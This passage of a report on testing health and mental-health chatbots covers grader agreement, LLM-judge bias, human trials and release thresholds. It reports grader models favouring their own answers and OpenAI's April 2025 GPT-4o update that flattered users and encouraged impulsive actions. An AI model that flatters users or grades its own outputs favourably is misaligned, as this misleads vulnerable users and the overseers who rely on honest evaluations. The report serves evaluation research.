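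The clinicians' agreement was 0.77 on Krippendorff's alpha, a measure similar to kappa that can handle more than two graders. Pairs of clinicians gave the same rating about 83% of the time. Because they used all four ratings fairly often, chance alone would have produced only about 28% agreement. Although the numbers look the same, an alpha of 0.77 is much stronger evidence of agreement than OpenAI's 77%.

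GPT-4o's agreement with the clinicians' consensus was 0.81, and the four models that Bentley tried as graders ranged from 0.77 to 0.82. A majority vote removes individual slips, which makes a consensus easier to match than an individual, so the 0.81 doesn't show that GPT-4o grades better than a clinician. When Bentley added GPT-4o to the clinicians as one more rater, alpha was 0.76, almost the same as without it. GPT-4o therefore performed about as well as another clinician from the same team.

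The graders' most important errors were the harms they missed. The consensus rating was "high potential for harm" in 106 of the 450 cases, and each of the four grader models caught between 82 and 90 of these. Running the same model again would find few of the rest, because each model gave nearly identical ratings across five runs.

Clinicians elsewhere might agree less, because these six worked for one employer, trained together and received feedback after every 30 conversations. A single "yes" in the question flow can move a rating from one extreme to the other, so a small difference in judgment can produce a large difference in ratings. The clinicians' most common disagreement was between "best practice" and "high potential for harm".

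The simulated users performed worse than the grader. The clinicians judged a user's suicide risk to be at the persona's intended level 72% of the time, but their judgment of how openly the user disclosed that risk matched the persona only 37% of the time. VERA-MH may therefore be a poor test of whether chatbots notice hidden risk, which is the hardest part of the task. The study also used the original ten personas, so its results don't cover conversations with the current 100.

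### When experts differ in good faith

High agreement shows that graders apply a guide in the same way, but not that the guide is right. For example, Reese, Zeneli and colleagues (2026), working mainly at the research organisation Apart Research, studied replies to people with psychosis in *Using LLM-as-a-Judge/Jury*. They collected 64 replies from four models, and two people graded them on seven yes-or-no criteria that psychologists and psychiatrists had helped to write. The two graders reached a kappa of 0.80 and settled their disagreements together, although neither had clinical training.

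Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.75 as a grader against this consensus, Alibaba's Qwen 0.68 and Moonshot's Kimi 0.56. Gemini matched the humans perfectly in judging whether a reply had failed to suggest professional help, an omission that is easy to see in the text. Graders did much worse at judging whether a reply had embellished the user's delusion.

The criteria themselves are debatable. Under them, a reply is faulty if it challenges a delusion, gives any advice beyond a referral or encourages the user to keep talking. OpenAI's desired reply to the user who believed that aircraft were inserting thoughts into their head does all three, so it fails by these criteria, even though both teams consulted clinicians.

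Psychiatrists can also disagree when they use the same guide. *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (Jafari, Rust and colleagues, 2026) is a Stanford-led study partly funded by Schmidt Sciences. Three psychiatrists practised together for 90 minutes, then rated 360 replies from 1 to 5 on eight qualities, such as empathy and correctness. Only about 27% of the variation in their ratings reflected differences between the replies. The rest came from differences between the psychiatrists and from measurement error. Their disagreement on suicide and self-harm was among the largest.

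Interviews suggested that the psychiatrists had different ideas of good care. One asked first whether a reply could hurt someone. Another worried that a safe but cold reply would make a person close the chat and not try again. The third emphasised cultural context and wanted the chatbot to state that it was an AI and not a professional. Few replies did so, and this psychiatrist gave 92% of the replies a 2 for handling boundaries. The third psychiatrist also gave a 2 to 96% of the replies that the first rated 4 for boundaries.

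Averaging those scores gives a 3, which neither psychiatrist thinks is right. Jafari and colleagues also doubt that discussion would help, because one expert would have to give up a defensible view. They recommend that teams report agreement separately for each quality, ask experts to state their approach before grading, and treat strong disagreement as a reason for human review. The study had only three psychiatrists, who rated each reply once, so it can't show whether their disagreements came from different schools of thought or from personal habits.

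The dispute over boundaries suggests a partial solution, which is to separate questions of fact from questions of policy. The psychiatrists would almost certainly have agreed on whether a reply states that it comes from an AI, even if they disagreed on whether it should. VERA-MH probably gets much of its agreement from this separation, since the people who write the guide make the value judgments and the graders mostly record what happened. The experts may still disagree about the policy, but outsiders can read it and object.

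### Correcting a failure rate for grader error

Once a team has a consensus it accepts, it can estimate how far a grader's mistakes distort a failure rate. Sensitivity here is the share of unsafe replies that the grader flags, and specificity is the share of safe replies that it passes. The flagged replies are a mixture of real failures and false alarms:

observed rate = sensitivity × true rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true rate)

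Solving for the true rate gives a correction that statisticians Rogan and Gladen published in 1978:

true rate = (observed rate + specificity − 1) ÷ (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Suppose a grader with 90% sensitivity and 97% specificity flags 8% of replies. The true failure rate is then (0.08 + 0.97 − 1) ÷ (0.90 + 0.97 − 1) = 0.05 ÷ 0.87, or about 5.7%. Out of 1,000 replies, about 57 are unsafe, and the grader flags 52 of them plus 28 of the 943 safe ones, for a total of 80.

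*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) shows that the raw rate can be too high or too low, depending on the true rate. This grader overstates failure rates below about 23% and understates those above. It also makes products look more alike than they are. If one chatbot fails 2% of the time and another 10%, the grader reports 4.7% and 11.7%, so a fivefold difference looks like a 2.5-fold difference.

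In the VERA-MH study, GPT-4o gave the rating "high potential for harm" 98 times, close to the consensus count of 106, because most of its misses and false alarms cancelled out. If the chatbot were much safer, the same grader would have fewer harms to miss and more good behavior to flag wrongly, so it would probably overstate the failure rate.

The correction depends on accurate estimates. If the specificity in the example were 95%, the true rate would be 3.5%, and if it were 99%, the rate would be 7.9%. A team that had tested the grader on only 100 safe replies couldn't rule out either specificity. When failures are rare, clinicians should therefore spend most of their grading time on safe replies, even though the unsafe ones seem more important. Lee and colleagues provide a margin of error that includes the uncertainty from this checking, which test reports usually leave out.

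A team also shouldn't assume that a grader's errors on one model apply to another. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026), a study from the job site Indeed, tested this assumption on two models with biology questions. The graders were much worse at telling right answers from wrong ones for one model than for the other, and applying the same correction to both could make the better model look worse. The VERA-MH results suggest there may be a similar problem, since GPT-4o's agreement with the consensus as a grader was 0.92 on conversations with GPT-4o itself and 0.71 on those with Gemini 3.

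### Graders that favour their own family

The 0.92 isn't evidence that GPT-4o favoured itself, because the clinicians also agreed with one another most on those conversations. Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026) tested for favouritism directly in *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, a Stanford-led study. Eight models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Alibaba each answered 620 questions that doctors had put to OpenEvidence, a medical information service. Each model ranked all eight answers to each question without being told who wrote them. For every answer, the researchers compared the rank from the model that wrote it with the average rank from the other seven.

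All eight models ranked their own answers higher than the other models did, by 1.22 places on average. For GPT-5.6 Sol, the gap was nearly three places. Bias is measured by comparing ranks for the same answer because a model may prefer its own answers when they are better. Claude Opus 5 ranked its answers above a competitor's 99.4% of the time, but the other models also ranked them highly, so its bias was just under one place.

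Hiding which model wrote each answer is not enough to prevent this bias. On a subset of questions, the average bias was 1.24 places with the models' names hidden and 1.15 with them shown. Removing the scoring guide also made little difference. The models are probably responding to a familiar style or way of reasoning. Models also favoured answers from their own model family by 1.27 places, although this figure includes each model's own answers. Physicians haven't finished reviewing the answers, so the study shows that each model ranks its own answers higher than other models do, but not which ranking a doctor would agree with.

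*Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) found that most graders gave too much credit to related models even when they used a detailed scoring guide. On HealthBench, however, two of Meta's Llama models were stricter with models related to them. The SIM-VAIL team therefore took a sensible precaution by having a competitor's model grade its conversations again.

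Using a grader from another company doesn't remove errors that all the models share. In the CounselBench study, nine models graded replies on the same scales as mental health professionals. USC Viterbi reports that the models rated the replies too highly and missed safety risks that the professionals had seen.

### When a panel of graders helps

Many teams grade replies with a panel of models and take the majority verdict. Suppose three graders are each wrong about 10% of replies. If their errors are independent, the majority will be wrong about only 2.8% of replies. If they are all wrong about the same replies, the panel will be wrong about 10%, so the extra graders add expense without improving accuracy.

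Real panels seem to be closer to the second case. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, a study from Apple, tested nine models from seven families on whether one sentence follows from another, a task for which 100 people had labeled every example. The number of independent votes that a panel is worth depends on how strongly its members' errors are correlated:

effective votes = number of graders ÷ (1 + (number of graders − 1) × average correlation)

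The average correlation between the models' errors was 0.39, so the nine models were equivalent to 9 ÷ (1 + 8 × 0.39), or about 2.2, independent votes. The panel was right 72.0% of the time, compared with 71.8% for its best member. If the errors had been independent, the panel would have been right about 94% of the time.

Judging sentences is a much narrower task than judging care, but the results for graded replies are similar. In the psychosis study, the panel of three scored 0.74 against the human consensus, slightly below the 0.75 that Gemini scored alone. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared panels with single graders on seven sets of material, and no panel clearly beat the most accurate single grader on any of them.

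A panel can still be useful because a team rarely knows in advance which grader is best. It also reduces the influence of any one model's favouritism, particularly if the team leaves out models related to the one being tested. Bentley recommends pooling several graders for VERA-MH for this reason. But even when all nine of Kohli's models agreed, they were wrong about 9% of the time. Clinicians who check a panel's work should therefore read some of the replies that every grader passed, as well as those on which the graders disagreed.

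## Trials with real people

Testers need human participants to find out whether people ask the right question, understand the answer, act on it and end up better or worse off. A clinician can't tell any of this by grading a reply. The tenant facing eviction might never mention that the papers came from a court. The person who lost their job might feel a little better after reading a warm, well-written message and still tell nobody about the suicidal thoughts. A simulated user can imitate vague messages, but it never has to decide whether to go to hospital, and it isn't better or worse off a month later.

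### The Oxford study of lay users

Bean and colleagues at the University of Oxford published the best-known trial of this kind in Nature Medicine in February 2026. Flashman (2026) reports in *The weakest link in AI health advice is the patient–AI model conversation* that they gave 1,298 UK adults medical scenarios covering ten conditions, from a common cold to gallstones. Participants had to work out what was probably wrong and what to do about it. The researchers randomly assigned them to use GPT-4o, Command R+, Llama 3 or some other method. Most people in the comparison group used a search engine.

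The team also gave the scenarios directly to the models. Science News' *Real-world medical questions stump AI chatbots* reports that the models named the condition 95% of the time and recommended the right action, such as calling a doctor, about 56% of the time. People who used the same models named the condition less than 35% of the time and chose the right action about 44% of the time. The comparison group, which did not use the chatbots, did slightly better at naming the condition, getting it right more than 40% of the time.

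In the conversations, participants gave information a little at a time, and partial or irrelevant details could mislead the models. Sometimes a model named the right condition and the participant ignored it. In one scenario, the patient had bleeding around the brain. GPT-4o correctly told one participant, who said they had "suddenly developed the worst headache ever", to seek help immediately. Another participant reported the same light sensitivity and stiff neck but described a "terrible headache". GPT-4o suggested that it was a migraine and recommended rest in a dark room, advice that could kill the patient.

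Adam Mahdi, who runs the Oxford lab, concluded that the models had the medical knowledge and the problem was their interaction with people. That fits the 60-point drop in naming the condition. It fits the choice of action less well, because the models alone got 44% of those wrong, so even a perfect conversation would have led to the right action only a little more than half the time.

The participants were also pretending to be ill, and they worked from a written description. Real patients don't have one, so they might leave out even more. But someone in severe pain has more reason to keep asking, and already knows whether the headache came on suddenly. The gap in real use could therefore be larger or smaller.

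### Do newer products narrow the gap?

All three models date from 2024, and the evidence on newer ones is mostly indirect. In September 2026, Hutnyan wrote in *Patient use of AI chatbots* that the medical field still knew "next to nothing" about patients who use general-purpose chatbots, because most research concerns tools built for health care.

In *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late*, Hua, Ayubcha and colleagues (2026) examined one likely cause of the Oxford result, using newer models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic but no human participants. They wrote four cases that open with a short, vague message, such as one from a person who is vomiting and suspects food poisoning. In 9 of 12 tests, the first reply gave home-care advice before the patient had answered any questions. The vomiting patient had diabetes and had skipped an insulin dose, but none of the models' first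 replies included a question about illnesses or medication.

A short system prompt telling the models to ask questions first reduced the nine cases to none. Even then, only one of the three models asked the vomiting patient about illness or medication at the start. Hua and colleagues ran each case once per model in each condition, so their results show that the problem persists in newer models but not how often it occurs.

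People seem to like it when a health chatbot asks them clarifying questions. In *Towards Better Health Conversations* (2025), Google researchers had participants try two chatbots on their own health questions. One asked clarifying questions in 87.7% of its first replies, the other in 8.0%. Participants rated the one that asked more questions as more helpful and better tailored to their situation, but had no clear preference for which to use next time. These ratings measure satisfaction and don't show whether the answers were correct.

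Another approach is to teach people how to use a chatbot. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *A community-codesigned LLM-powered chatbot for primary care*, ran a trial with 2,113 people in 11 Chinese provinces. The researchers came mainly from Chinese medical institutes and universities, and some worked for the technology company Tencent. All participants consulted a health chatbot built on OpenAI's GPT-4o mini. Half first watched video lessons of up to 30 seconds on skills such as starting and ending a conversation. Evaluators who read the conversations scored awareness of health needs at 2.95 with the lessons and 2.34 without.

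The gain was twice as large for people aged 40 and over as for younger people, and smaller in rural areas than in cities. The score came from the conversations, so it doesn't show whether anyone acted on what they learned.

Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues (2026), in *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI*, tested Google's AMIE on 100 patients at a Boston clinic. Google researchers and doctors at the hospital that runs the clinic did the study, and Google's parent company paid for it. AMIE took each patient's medical history by text chat, asking the questions itself, and then listed possible diagnoses for the patient to discuss with a doctor a few days later. The list included the final diagnosis for 90% of the 98 patients who kept that appointment, and the final diagnosis was at the top for 56%.

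The 90% is not comparable with Oxford's 35% because Bean and colleagues scored what the participant concluded, while Brodeur and colleagues scored a list of up to seven possible diagnoses that AMIE had written. A closer comparison would require asking AMIE's patients what they thought they had. Those patients may also have been easier to interview than most. They had to have English as their primary language and use a device other than a phone, and they were younger than the clinic's usual urgent-care patients. Products that ask better questions probably narrow the gap, but no one has yet measured by how much.

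### Emotional effects over several weeks

Loneliness and dependence on a chatbot develop slowly, so a trial has to run longer than the minutes a medical scenario takes. In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) followed 981 adults for four weeks. They asked everyone to use ChatGPT, running GPT-4o, for at least five minutes a day. The researchers work at the MIT Media Lab and at OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT.

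The team randomly assigned people to one of three formats (text, a neutral voice or a more expressive voice) and one of three kinds of conversation (personal topics, impersonal topics or anything they liked), which made nine groups. Questionnaires measured loneliness, contact with other people, emotional dependence on the chatbot and problematic use.

On average, people ended the month slightly less lonely but also socialising slightly less. Every group used a chatbot, so holidays or a change of season could explain both results, as Fang and colleagues acknowledge. After adjustment for time spent, people who used the expressive voice scored slightly lower on dependence than people who used text, by 0.11 points on a five-point scale. The voice groups talked for longer, probably because of the voice, so adjusting for time removes part of its effect.

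The most widely applicable result is that people who spent more time with ChatGPT ended up lonelier, more dependent on it and less sociable. But participants chose how long to talk, so long conversations may have isolated people, or people who were already becoming isolated may have talked for longer. Fang and colleagues adjusted for how lonely each person was at the start, which helps but can't account for events during the trial, such as a breakup.

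Participants averaged 5.3 minutes a day, barely more than the study required, and the heaviest user averaged 28 minutes. The results may therefore be weak evidence about someone who has lost a job and talks to a chatbot for hours every night.

Researchers at Dartmouth College built Therabot, a chatbot trained on material based on established psychotherapy. *Randomized trial of a generative AI chatbot for mental health treatment*, by Heinz, Mackin and Trudeau, describes a trial of the chatbot in 210 adults with major depression, generalised anxiety or a high risk of an eating disorder. The team recruited participants through Meta advertisements and randomly assigned them to Therabot or a waiting list.

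Among Therabot users, depressive symptoms fell by 51% on average, anxiety symptoms by 31% and concerns related to eating disorders by 19%, according to Dartmouth's *Nicholas Jacobson Recognized for Foundational Therabot Trial* (2026). Therabot's effect is smaller than these figures because people often sign up for a trial when they feel worst, and some would have improved anyway. For example, if depressive symptoms had fallen by 15% among people on the waiting list (an invented figure), Therabot would have accounted for about 36 of the 51 percentage points.

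Psychiatric News' *Therapeutic Chatbot Shows Promise in Randomized Clinical Trial* (2025) reports that Therabot outperformed the waiting list. A waiting list is an easy comparison, since people on it know they aren't being treated and may put off looking for other help. It is also realistic. In Dartmouth's *First Therapy Chatbot Trial Yields Mental Health Benefits* (2025), Nicholas Jacobson, one of the researchers, says that the United States has about 1,600 patients with depression or anxiety for every available provider. The trial is good evidence that a chatbot built for treatment can help, but it doesn't show that ChatGPT would help too.

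### Trials in working clinics

Penda Health, a chain of clinics in Nairobi, Kenya, has a tool for clinicians called AI Consult that runs GPT-4o in the background of each visit. It checks the clinician's notes and shows a green, yellow or red signal, and the clinician has to acknowledge a red one before continuing. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) reports on 39,849 visits to 15 clinics over 11 weeks. OpenAI paid for the study, took part in the analysis and chose the physicians who graded the visits.

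Penda gave AI Consult to a random half of the clinicians in each clinic. A panel of 108 physicians graded the notes from 5,666 visits without knowing which clinicians had the tool. Clinicians with it made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors. Judging by the other figures in the paper, diagnostic errors occurred in about 29% of visits with the tool and 35% without it, and treatment errors in about 48% with it and 55% without it.

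The patients' own reports are less conclusive. In follow-up calls after eight days, 3.8% of patients in the AI group and 4.3% in the other group said they were not feeling better, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Fewer than four in ten patients answered the calls. Most people with everyday illnesses also recover within a week or so, so even a helpful tool might make little visible difference.

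The graders saw only the notes, and AI Consult comments on the notes, so a clinician who wrote more down could score better without treating anyone differently. History-taking errors, which probably depend most on what the clinician writes, fell the most, by 32%.

During the first month, clinicians with AI Consult were only slightly less likely than their colleagues to leave a red problem unresolved. Penda then coached them and showed each one how they ranked against their peers, so the results reflect the combined effect of the tool and the coaching.

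*An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* (Tao, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial of a chatbot that interviews patients just before they see a specialist. Researchers from Tencent and from Chinese medical institutes and universities randomly assigned 2,069 patients at two hospitals to use the chatbot alone, use it with staff help, or not use it. Consultations averaged 3.1 minutes with the chatbot and 4.4 minutes without it, and patients who used it found it easier to communicate with the doctor. Staff help made no measurable difference.

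Patients used the chatbot for about 3.5 minutes, which saved the doctor 1.3 minutes. That may be worthwhile in a crowded hospital. For coordinating care, specialists gave the chatbot's reports more than double the score of the usual ones, but the usual ones gave only the patient's age and sex. Like Korom and colleagues, this team found clear improvements in how care was delivered, which are much easier to detect than improvements in health.

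### Designing a trial

Researchers first have to choose between giving volunteers scenarios and enrolling patients. Scenarios are cheap to run, have known answers and can include emergencies, because nobody is harmed if a participant mistakes a brain haemorrhage for a migraine. Patients have real symptoms and real reasons to act, but an ethical trial has to exclude the most urgent cases. The Boston clinic's staff ruled out emergencies before any patient used AMIE. Scenarios may therefore be the only way to study some of the most dangerous mistakes with human participants. They work less well for emotional distress, because a volunteer can read out a description of hopelessness without feeling hopeless.

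The choice of comparison group determines what question the trial can answer:

| Comparison | Question it answers | Example |
|---|---|---|
| A waiting list | Is the chatbot better than waiting? | Therabot trial |
| Whatever people normally use | Is it better than a web search? | Oxford study |
| The same chatbot, used differently | Which design or preparation works better? | Fang and colleagues, Li and colleagues |
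| A professional | Is its judgment as good as a clinician's? | Brodeur and colleagues |

For a chatbot open to the public, web search is usually the most informative comparison, because many people would otherwise use it. Li and colleagues wanted a group that received ordinary care but couldn't include one, because there were too few doctors and those available were reluctant to have their work recorded.

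It is hard to compare AI systems fairly with professionals. In the Boston study, physicians who didn't know whether AMIE or a doctor had written the diagnoses and treatment plans judged them about equally good overall, although the doctors' plans were more practical and cost-effective. But the doctors had met the patients and could read AMIE's list of diagnoses beforehand.

Follow-up should last long enough for the harm to appear. A wrong answer about a headache matters within hours, but a habit of seeking reassurance may take weeks to form. Longer studies lose participants, though. *More than Decision Support* (2026), a four-week diary study of patients who used chatbots in China, started with 42 participants and ended with 25. Seven withdrew or lost contact, and the researchers excluded ten whose entries were too brief or irrelevant. People who write little may be the ones who get the least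 from a chatbot, so a trial should report on them too.

Detecting rare harms takes far more people than any of these trials had. Suppose a chatbot doubled the risk of a serious crisis over one month from 1 in 1,000 to 2 in 1,000. By the usual statistical standards, a trial would need about 23,500 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the increase. A trial of a few hundred people therefore can't show that a chatbot is safe for the few who are most at risk, even if it shows that the chatbot helps on average.

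### Protecting the participants

Participants can be harmed in a trial, so the team needs to write stopping rules before the trial starts. In the Boston study, a doctor watched every conversation live by screen-sharing. The doctor had to step in if there was an immediate risk of harm to the patient or others, if the chat caused significant distress or might lead to clinical harm, or if the patient asked to stop. The team also paused after the first ten patients to check that this supervision was working.

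The doctors never had to stop any of the 100 conversations, though the true rate of conversations that need stopping could still be as high as about 3%. They corrected or added to three of the chats according to Brodeur and colleagues, and as many as six according to Live Well News' *Google's AI chatbot took medical histories from 98 real patients* (2026). In one chat, AMIE had described a past operation as a future one.

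The study excluded mental health complaints because nobody had yet tested AMIE on them, even in simulations. But one patient, whose clinic records gave another reason for the visit, turned out during the chat to want to discuss a mental health problem. Every health trial therefore needs a crisis plan, even if it tries to exclude sensitive topics.

A trial of an emotional support chatbot should start with people who have mild problems, then admit people at higher risk once the safeguards have worked. Excluding everyone at risk of suicide would make the trial safer, but the results wouldn't apply to the people who most need protection. People put on a waiting list for comparison need the same crisis cover as those using the chatbot and must be free to seek treatment elsewhere.

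A doctor can watch a half-hour interview but not a month of late-night conversations, so a longer trial could use a classifier to flag possible danger, keep a clinician on call and give participants a phone number that reaches a person. The consent form should state how soon someone will read a flagged message, because participants may assume that someone is always watching. The Therabot researchers warned that, without clinician oversight, generative AI can become dangerous to people in crisis.

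This protection also changes what the trial measures. If a doctor corrects a bad answer straight after the chat, the patient never acts on it, and the team can't find out what would have happened at home. The team can partly solve this by asking participants what they intend to do next before the doctor speaks to them. In the lost-job case, the participant might say "go to bed and not think about it", which is worth recording even though the clinician then has to act on it.

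### Are trials too slow?

Developers replace models every few months, and a trial can take a year or more from planning to publication. The Oxford, MIT and Penda studies all used GPT-4o, which is no longer available in ChatGPT. In the Boston study, Brodeur and colleagues switched AMIE from Gemini 2.5 Pro to the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash after 50 conversations because replies had become too slow. They expected only a minimal loss of quality, but the main results combine both versions.

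Some findings are about how people behave, which is a good reason to keep testing with people. Patients will probably go on leaving out details whichever model they use, and the models in the Oxford study already named conditions so well that a more knowledgeable model could hardly have improved that score. But this is only weak evidence that the old result holds for a new model, which could remove part of the problem by asking how a headache started.

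Another reply is that a trial can test a way of working that outlasts the model. Penda designed AI Consult to make GPT-4o easy to replace with another model. Its approach to alerts and coaching would probably remain useful, but the 16% reduction in errors applies only to the version tested. A new model might miss different errors or raise so many red alerts that clinicians stop reading them.

Trials can also be faster than critics assume. Penda collected its data in 11 weeks, mostly from records it already kept, and the results came out about three months later. It also ran AI Consult in a "shadow mode" that logged alerts without showing them to clinicians. A team could use this mode to check a replacement model before anyone relies on it. A scenario study could be even faster. A developer that keeps the scenarios, ethics approval and a pool of volunteers ready could rerun the study for each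 major model and compare the results with simulated users' conversations.

The objection is hardest to answer for emotional dependence, because researchers can't observe six months of use in six weeks. A long trial could instead let the product update as usual, record the date of every change and keep a comparison group without access. This would measure the effect of using a changing product, as users do in practice, but researchers couldn't attribute that effect to any one model.

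## Deciding whether a system is ready for release

A developer usually has to decide whether to launch before any trial is finished, using test scores with margins of error and some comments from people who tried the product. Much of the company is counting on the launch date, and under that pressure almost any results can look good enough. A careful team therefore decides before testing which results would stop the launch.

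The most practical public guide to this step is the *Starter Kit for Testing LLM-Based Applications for Safety and Reliability* (2026) from IMDA, the Singapore government agency that regulates and promotes digital technology. The kit's guidelines are voluntary and cover finished products, not just the models inside them. They draw on tests by more than 30 companies and comments from more than 60.

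### Setting pass marks

IMDA has teams rate each risk by severity and likelihood. Severity is higher in fields such as medicine, in conversations about suicide or abuse, and when users include children or people in distress. Likelihood is higher when users can type anything, when nobody checks the output before it takes effect, or when there is too much output to check. A public chatbot that receives the message about the lost job rates high on nearly all of these factors.

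A team should test more when the stakes are higher. It can cover more topics and kinds of user, or test a single situation more thoroughly with small variations and repeated runs. A team that can't repeat everything can run the full set once and repeat only the prompts that got borderline replies.

For severe or irreversible harms, such as self-harm, IMDA recommends a hard gate, meaning a pass mark of zero failures. For less serious failures, a team can compare the product with a human doing the same job, a competitor, the underlying model or the previous version. Litmus, a testing service for Singapore's government agencies, has 1,600 prompts and a default pass mark of 95% safe replies, so a chatbot can give up to 80 unsafe replies and still pass. But a single serious failure, such as harmful specialised advice, requires investigation whatever the total.

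Here are invented pass marks for the message about the lost job:

| Failure | Pass mark |
|---|---|
| Supplies the fact to someone who has shown signs of danger | No failures in 3,000 conversations |
| Gives a helpline number and ends the conversation | At most 2%, and no worse than the current version |
| Questions someone who was only curious | At most 5%, and no worse than the current version |

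Good results in one row can't offset bad results in another. The third row keeps developers from passing the first row by making the chatbot refuse everything.

IMDA wants teams to set these marks before testing, so that nobody adjusts them to suit the results. It allows changes afterwards if the team documents the evidence for them. For example, a team would have good reason to tighten a mark if a product passed by being right 99% of the time but turned out to be dangerous in the remaining 1%. Loosening a mark for a version that has just failed it is much harder to justify, and someone outside the product team should probably have to approve it.

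A hard gate also means little unless the team sets the number of test conversations in advance. A chatbot that fails in 1% of conversations would get through 50 without a failure about 61% of the time (0.99⁵⁰ ≈ 0.61), but through 300 only about 5% of the time. Retesting weakens the gate too. If the team makes ten changes that don't help and runs 300 new conversations after each, the chatbot has about a 40% chance of passing at least once. IMDA tells teams to fix failures and retest until they meet the gate, so they should also record the number of attempts.

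### No worse than the current version

Small tests can't show that a new version meets a requirement to be no worse than the current one. Suppose the current chatbot handles 94% of 300 conversations well and its replacement handles 92%. The margin of error on the difference is about four percentage points, so the new version could be six points worse or two points better. If a team approves new versions whenever the difference is "not statistically significant", a smaller test makes it easier for a worse version to pass.

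A better rule is to choose the largest acceptable loss in advance, such as two percentage points, and launch only if the results rule out a larger one. If both versions really score 94%, an 80% chance of passing requires testing each on roughly 1,700 conversations. Testing both versions on the same situations reduces that number somewhat, because differences in difficulty cancel out.

Small losses can also accumulate. If five releases each lose two points but still pass, the product ends up ten points worse. The invented marks for the lost-job message therefore include a fixed limit as well as a comparison.

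### How many tests a rare failure needs

Suppose a chatbot gets through n test conversations without a single failure. Its true failure rate, p, could still be above zero. The chance of n clean conversations in a row is:

(1 − p)ⁿ

To find the highest rate that is still reasonably consistent with a clean result, set this chance to 5% and take logarithms of both sides:

n × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05) ≈ −3

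When p is small, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so:

p ≈ 3 ÷ n

Statisticians call this the rule of three. It gives an upper 95% bound on the true failure rate. If the rate were any higher, a test would find no failures less than 5% of the time.

If 300 test conversations produce no failures, the upper bound on the failure rate is 1%. OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users have conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. For a product with a billion weekly users, that share would be 1.5 million people. If each had one such conversation a week, a 1% failure rate would mean 15,000 failures every week. The test can't rule out that many, though the true number could be far lower or even zero.

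Showing that the failure rate is below 1 in 1,000 takes about 3,000 conversations without a failure. If one of them fails, the team needs about 4,700 in total to support the same claim. If the team fixes the fault instead, the earlier conversations came from the old version, so strictly the count starts again.

By this standard, many published tests are small. Anthropic seems to have run about fifty conversations for some models. Even with no failures in fifty conversations, the true failure rate could be as high as about 6%. With no failures on Alaska's 16 probate questions, it could be as high as about 17%. Both bounds would be higher if an automated grader missed some failures.

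Cost is a poor reason for a large developer to test too little. At the prices Spring Health reported for its suicide-risk test, 3,000 simulated conversations would probably cost a few thousand dollars. Writing enough different situations is harder, and they are needed because the rule of three assumes independent trials, which repeats of one prompt are not.

Suppose a team runs 30 prompts ten times each. If a chatbot handles a prompt well once, it will probably do so again, so the second run reveals less than a new prompt would. The formula for the effective votes of a panel of graders also works here:

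effective conversations = total ÷ (1 + (runs per prompt − 1) × correlation)

If runs of the same prompt have a correlation of 0.5, the 300 conversations give as much information as 300 ÷ (1 + 9 × 0.5), or about 55, independent ones. The bound then rises from 1% to about 5.5%. If every prompt always gave the same result, the 300 conversations would be equivalent to only 30. Simulated users vary their wording, which lowers the correlation, but ten conversations with the same warehouse manager still cover the same problems. Repeats show how consistently a chatbot handles a particular situation, but they can't reveal weaknesses in situations nobody wrote a prompt for.

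The bound also applies only to conversations like those in the test, which may be harder or calmer than real ones.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

Pass marks don't catch a failure that the team hasn't set one for. On April 24, 2025, OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT, and it finished the next day. The updated model flattered users, confirmed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's first statement on the problem, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. OpenAI published a longer account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), on May 2.

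The cause was in training, where OpenAI combines several reward signals to rate a model's replies. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and changed how memory and fresher data were used. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that users' ratings sometimes favoured agreeable replies.

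Before launch, OpenAI ran automated tests of the model's abilities and behavior, and the results generally looked good. Its safety tests included questions about suicide and health, but the tests that could block a launch dealt mostly with malicious users. The company then gave the new version to a small number of users in an A/B test to compare their reactions with those of other users, and those who got the new version seemed to like it.

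OpenAI also had experienced staff talk to the model, in what it calls "vibe checks". Some testers thought the model's behavior "felt" slightly off, and some were concerned about its changed tone and style. None explicitly named sycophancy as the problem. OpenAI had been discussing the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time and had researchers working on emotional reliance, but none of its release tests measured sycophancy.

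OpenAI launched the model because users in the A/B test had reacted well, despite testers' vague unease. It later called this "the wrong call". The test results were weaker evidence than they seemed because OpenAI had trained the model partly on users' approval and then used that approval, including thumbs-up ratings, to check it. A model that had learned to please people would do well on that check. The testers' impressions were more independent evidence, though nobody could quantify them.

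OpenAI watched user feedback and internal data for two days. By Sunday, April 27, it could see that something was wrong, and late that night it changed the system prompt to reduce the problem. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. The withdrawal was quick, but the update had already reached ChatGPT's general users.

The failure also went against OpenAI's existing Model Spec, a public document on how its models should behave, which discourages sycophancy. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, told Fortune (2025) it was concerning that the company had released a model whose goals so clearly differed from the ones it wanted. To block a launch for breaking a written rule, a company needs a test for that rule and a pass mark.

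OpenAI promised to add sycophancy tests to its release process and to treat behavior problems, such as deception, unreliability or personality flaws, as reasons to block a launch. It committed to blocking launches on the basis of rough measurements or testers' impressions, even when A/B tests look good. Some updates would first go to volunteers in an "alpha" phase. The company also promised to announce even subtle updates and list their known limitations. It had said little about this update because it expected the effect to be small.

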